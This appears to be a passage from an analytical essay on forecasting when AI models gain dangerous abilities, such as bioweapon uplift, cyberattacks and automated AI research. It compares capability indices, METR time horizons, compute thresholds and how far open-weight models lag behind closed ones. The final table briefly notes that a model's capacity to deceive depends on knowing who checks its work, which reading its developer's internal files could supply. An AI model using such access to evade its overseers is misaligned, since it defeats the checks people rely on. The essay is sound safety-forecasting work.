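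Whole-task thresholds are closer to the danger than a test of recall, but they are much harder to measure. A trial like Active Site's takes months, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks and smaller trials. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests with novices, which usually involved very few people, helped persuade it to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

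"Could not rule out" is a lower standard than showing that a model is dangerous, and it suits the available evidence. A model that does badly on tests of both recall and troubleshooting, even when performing at its best with a search tool, is unlikely to provide much uplift, but one that does well on both might provide a lot or, like the models in the laboratory trial, only a little.

FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent.

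## How should a forecast of danger weigh reasoning against knowledge?

Developers' thresholds describe what a dangerous model could do, but a forecaster also has to say when one will exist. To get a date, forecasters commonly extend the trend of a single capability index, extend the trend in the length of tasks that models complete, forecast each ability separately, or use training compute as a stand-in for ability. Only separate forecasts of each ability distinguish reasoning from knowledge. The other three methods give each some weight, but the forecaster doesn't choose how much.

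### Extending a single index

To use an index, a forecaster fits a line to the leading models' scores, decides what score a dangerous model would have, and finds the date when the line reaches that score. Ho and colleagues put all models on one scale and found that the leading models gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line from late 2025 gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028.

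A score of 4.4 means little by itself, so they converted scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, this gives just under 4 minutes, close to what METR measured. The forecast for October 2028 is tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

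*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that in *LessWrong*-style debates about whether progress is linear or exponential, the answer mostly depends on the choice of scale. The index rises linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but the two graphs show much the same thing with the vertical axis stretched. Nobody knows whether equal steps on either scale are equal steps in ability.

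Rescaling the capability axis changes the forecast of when a model becomes dangerous, though not the actual date, because forecasters tend to extend straight lines and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

The rate of progress can also change. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. At that rate, progress that used to take three years would take about 19 months. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence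 METR had found most informative.

### Extending the length of tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
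4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

A model with a 12-hour horizon can do half the tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show the model's limit. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set.

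This uncertainty has a large effect on dates. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. The forecast is:

months until danger = doubling time × log₂(160 ÷ current horizon)

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 15 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 5 months | 9 months |

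The forecast dates run from July 2026 to January 2029. METR's long-run doubling time is seven months, but the recent pace is closer to four.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

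Even careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a guess made at the start of 2026, when the longest AI time horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was halfway there by February.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

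The gap is wider on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons predicted from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using testers who are new to the material, while an employee who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time.

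The gap matters more for some dangers than for others. An attempt to break into a computer has a clear result and often resembles METR's cybersecurity tasks, so the time horizon may be a fair guide to this danger. It is a worse guide to AI research, where people disagree about whether a result is good. Software tasks also don't show whether someone can keep cells alive in a laboratory.

### Forecasting each ability separately

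A forecast that treats reasoning and knowledge separately needs a current level, a trend and a threshold for each, plus a rule for combining the two. The rule can matter more than the trends, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a model's reasoning starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, while its knowledge stays at −1. Both thresholds are 0, and the model becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time. Under the compensatory rule, where strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, its chance of success after t years is:

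σ(t − 1)

This reaches 0.5 after one year. Under the conjunctive rule, where the task needs both abilities at once, the chance is:

σ(t) × σ(−1) = σ(t) × 0.27

Since σ(t) is always below 1, the chance never exceeds 0.27, and the model never becomes dangerous however well it reasons.

Now give the model a search tool that raises its effective knowledge to 2. The compensatory forecast is 0.88 at the start, so the model is already past the threshold. The conjunctive forecast is σ(t) × 0.88, which reaches 0.5 when σ(t) is 0.57, after 0.27 years. A tool that works less well might raise knowledge only to 0.5:

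| Effective knowledge | Compensatory rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (no lookup) | 1 year | Never |
| 0.5 (poor lookup) | Already passed | 17 months |
| 2 (good lookup) | Already passed | About 3 months |

A forecaster who adds the two abilities into one index is using the compensatory rule, perhaps without realising it.

The "never" result also depends on setting the danger threshold at a 50 percent chance of success. If a 10 percent chance counts as dangerous, the model is dangerous from the start under either rule, even without lookup, because its chance of success is already 27 percent under one rule and 13 percent under the other.

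Repeated attempts can help too. If each attempt has a 27 percent chance of success, three independent attempts will succeed at least once 61 percent of the time. But attempts aren't independent if the same fact is missing from all of them, so more attempts help a model that reasons unreliably much more than one that lacks a fact it can't guess.

For a conjunctive task, the mathematics also gives an answer to how much weight each ability should get. A small gain in one ability raises the chance of success, in percentage terms, in proportion to:

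weight = 1 − σ(ability − threshold)

The right weights change as models improve, and a new tool can suddenly reverse which is larger. At the start of the example, reasoning has a weight of 0.50 and knowledge 0.73. Two years later, reasoning has risen to 2 and its weight has fallen to 0.12, so a small gain in knowledge matters six times as much as an equal gain in reasoning. With good lookup from the start, the weights are 0.50 for reasoning and 0.12 for knowledge, so a gain in reasoning matters four times as much.

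The numbers for such a forecast are hard to get, because few benchmarks measure one ability alone and there is no trend to extend for an ability that no model has yet shown. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should estimate the difficulty from the computing power of the human brain, the available data and how easily a developer can check results. A list of notable AI abilities from 2016, for instance, included neither programming nor mathematics.

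### Weigh reasoning more, because facts can be looked up

Andrej Karpathy's cognitive core and Sam Altman's ideal of a tiny model with every tool are both based on the assumption that stored facts matter less than reasoning. Karpathy and Altman were talking about useful models, but the same argument applies to harmful ones.

Some of the best evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, lists scores with and without tools (in percent):

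| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 51.1 | 70.0 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 58.8 | 16.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 57.2 | 3.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 6.5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 without tools and 4.4 points above it with them. Tools seem to have made up for whatever it lacked. However, tools can also do calculations, the models may not all have had the same tools, and a search might turn up the exam's answers.

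The argument is weaker where a model doesn't know what to look for, as with the historian's letter from Petrograd, or where nobody has published the answer. The computer-only biology trial also counts against it, because novices without AI did far worse than those with it, even though all of them could search the internet. Some people may be unable to find or understand facts that anyone can look up, so a model can provide uplift just by supplying them.

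### Weigh knowledge and practical skill more, because they are the bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued in the 1970s that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge. Olvera makes a similar case about biological weapons, where planning is only one of many steps. Data filtering also rests on the idea that a model can't do much harm without the right knowledge.

The laboratory trial seems to support it, since AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished. But Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that bad reasoning by the models explains part of what looked like a lack of manual skill.

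Manual skill may still be the last thing AI acquires. Erdil expects scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient ways to see and move but not to do science. If so, a lack of manual skill would long limit what a model could do alone, but it would matter much less when the model worked with a trained biologist, who already has that skill.

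The position is wrong about practical skill in hacking, because a model can operate a computer itself. It is partly right about AI research, where the scarce ability is judging which ideas are worth testing. A model can't look up this judgement, and present training doesn't improve it quickly.

### Use one index, because abilities rise together

Ho and colleagues treat their single number as a simplification, but others rely more heavily on an index. Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

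An index works well for large, general models from leading developers, whose abilities really have risen together. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what can go wrong with other models. It is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index used by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, but the scores listed by IT之家 differ widely from task to task:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
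| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 57.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Diamond set | 39.4 | 55.1 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 74.7 | 83.0 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 20.7 | 30.4 |

Moonshot's model is better than Fable 5.1 at general command-line work but clearly worse at exploiting security flaws, as one would expect after Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training. A forecaster who had only the index would expect the two models to be equally good at hacking. The comparison is inexact because Fable 5.1's scores are for a version that can fall back on another model.

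Small distilled models such as VibeThinker-3B are a problem for the same reason, because one middling score would describe neither their reasoning nor their knowledge.

An index is therefore a reasonable starting point for the next leading model. For a small, distilled or filtered model, the forecaster should test reasoning and knowledge separately. These models are also the hardest to control after release.

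### Training compute as a proxy

Forecasters who work from compute estimate how much the first dangerous model will need, then calculate when developers will use that much. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and a dangerous model needs ten times the compute of today's largest run, developers will reach that level in log(10) ÷ log(4) years, or about 1.7 years.

Lawmakers use compute more simply, to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they need a finished model to test its capabilities.

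VibeThinker-3B falls far below both lines. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and the Coder versions on a further 5.5 trillion, which makes 23.5 trillion in all:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 1/24 of the European threshold and less than 1/200 of the Californian one. The estimate excludes VibeThinker-3B's later training, but that would have to use 23 times as much compute as training the base model did to reach even the European threshold.

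Distillation is a large part of the reason, because VibeThinker-3B's total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger models it learned from. The AI Act's introductory text does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If a teacher model with 40 billion active parameters generated 100 billion tokens, that would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2 percent of the base model's total.

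Large open-weight models can also stay under the higher threshold, California's 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at once. Training it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. If Moonshot pretrained it on as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, pretraining took about a ninth of California's threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to that.

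Better training methods could make low training compute even less reassuring. Erdil estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by age 30. By that estimate, everything a 30-year-old has learned took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold.

Compute thresholds are still useful, because new abilities have usually appeared first in models that took a great deal of compute, and a threshold is a simple way to make sure that somebody tests those models. But it is a poor guide to which models will have those abilities next. A low compute total is also better evidence that a model lacks broad knowledge than that it reasons badly, because facts are harder to compress than reasoning. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and could use that power if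 a small model turned out to be dangerous.

### How soon open-weight models follow

For many dangers, the date that matters is when an open-weight model gains the ability, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

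The lag grows every day until the next open release, so figures from launch day make it look shorter than it usually is. Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.
- The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
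- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

Open-weight models trail closed models by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, which suggests that some open-weight developers train for the public tests. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the private benchmarks. If a closed model first manages a harmful task in January, an open-weight model might follow in April, going by Raschka's latest figure, or between September and November, going by the private benchmarks.

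How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models probably also differs between abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi judged that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was closer to the leading models in its later training than in its pretraining. He attributed part of its strength to distillation from Claude. If he is right, open-weight models gain reasoning sooner than broad knowledge, and a danger limited by reasoning ability will spread faster than one limited by factual knowledge.

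Mozilla's figures also show why nobody should extend the trend in the lag very far. Horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open-weight models would catch up completely in about 11 months, but a developer that learns partly from closed models' outputs will find it harder to overtake those models than to follow them.

Someone who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. A criminal group could rent the hardware, but a person acting alone may have to wait for a smaller model distilled from this one.

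### What to record for each danger

A forecaster can find out whether reasoning or knowledge limits a model more by testing it on the same task with different kinds of help. Suppose the model succeeds 10 percent of the time alone, 15 percent when testers supply all the relevant facts, and 60 percent when they supply a sound plan. Reasoning is then the main limit, and filtering out facts would have little effect. If a search tool raises the model's success from 10 to 14 percent, search provides most of the gain that supplying the facts would.

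For each danger, the forecaster should record which ability is scarce, how fast it is improving, and whether tools can supply it. On the evidence available in December 2026, the record might look like this:

| Danger | Scarce ability | Trend | Can tools supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons made by novices | Choosing and correcting methods, then laboratory skill | Advice has improved since 2025, but few trials measure laboratory skill | Search can find papers, and robotic laboratories can do some of the work |
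| Cyberattacks with known methods | Little is scarce | Attacks have risen sharply since September 2026 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks that need a new flaw | Reasoning about code | Improving quickly, because a program can check the result | In part, since tools can test a guess but not make it |
| Automated AI research | Judgement about what to test | Well behind coding | No, although tools can run the experiments |
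| Deception by a model | Knowledge of who checks its work, and how | Few direct measurements | Yes, if the model can read its developer's internal files |

The entry on tools needs checking most often. Better reasoning usually takes a new round of training, but a developer can connect an existing model to a search engine, a private database or a robotic laboratory in an afternoon. Each entry should therefore name the tools the model had during testing, and the forecaster should repeat the test when those tools change.
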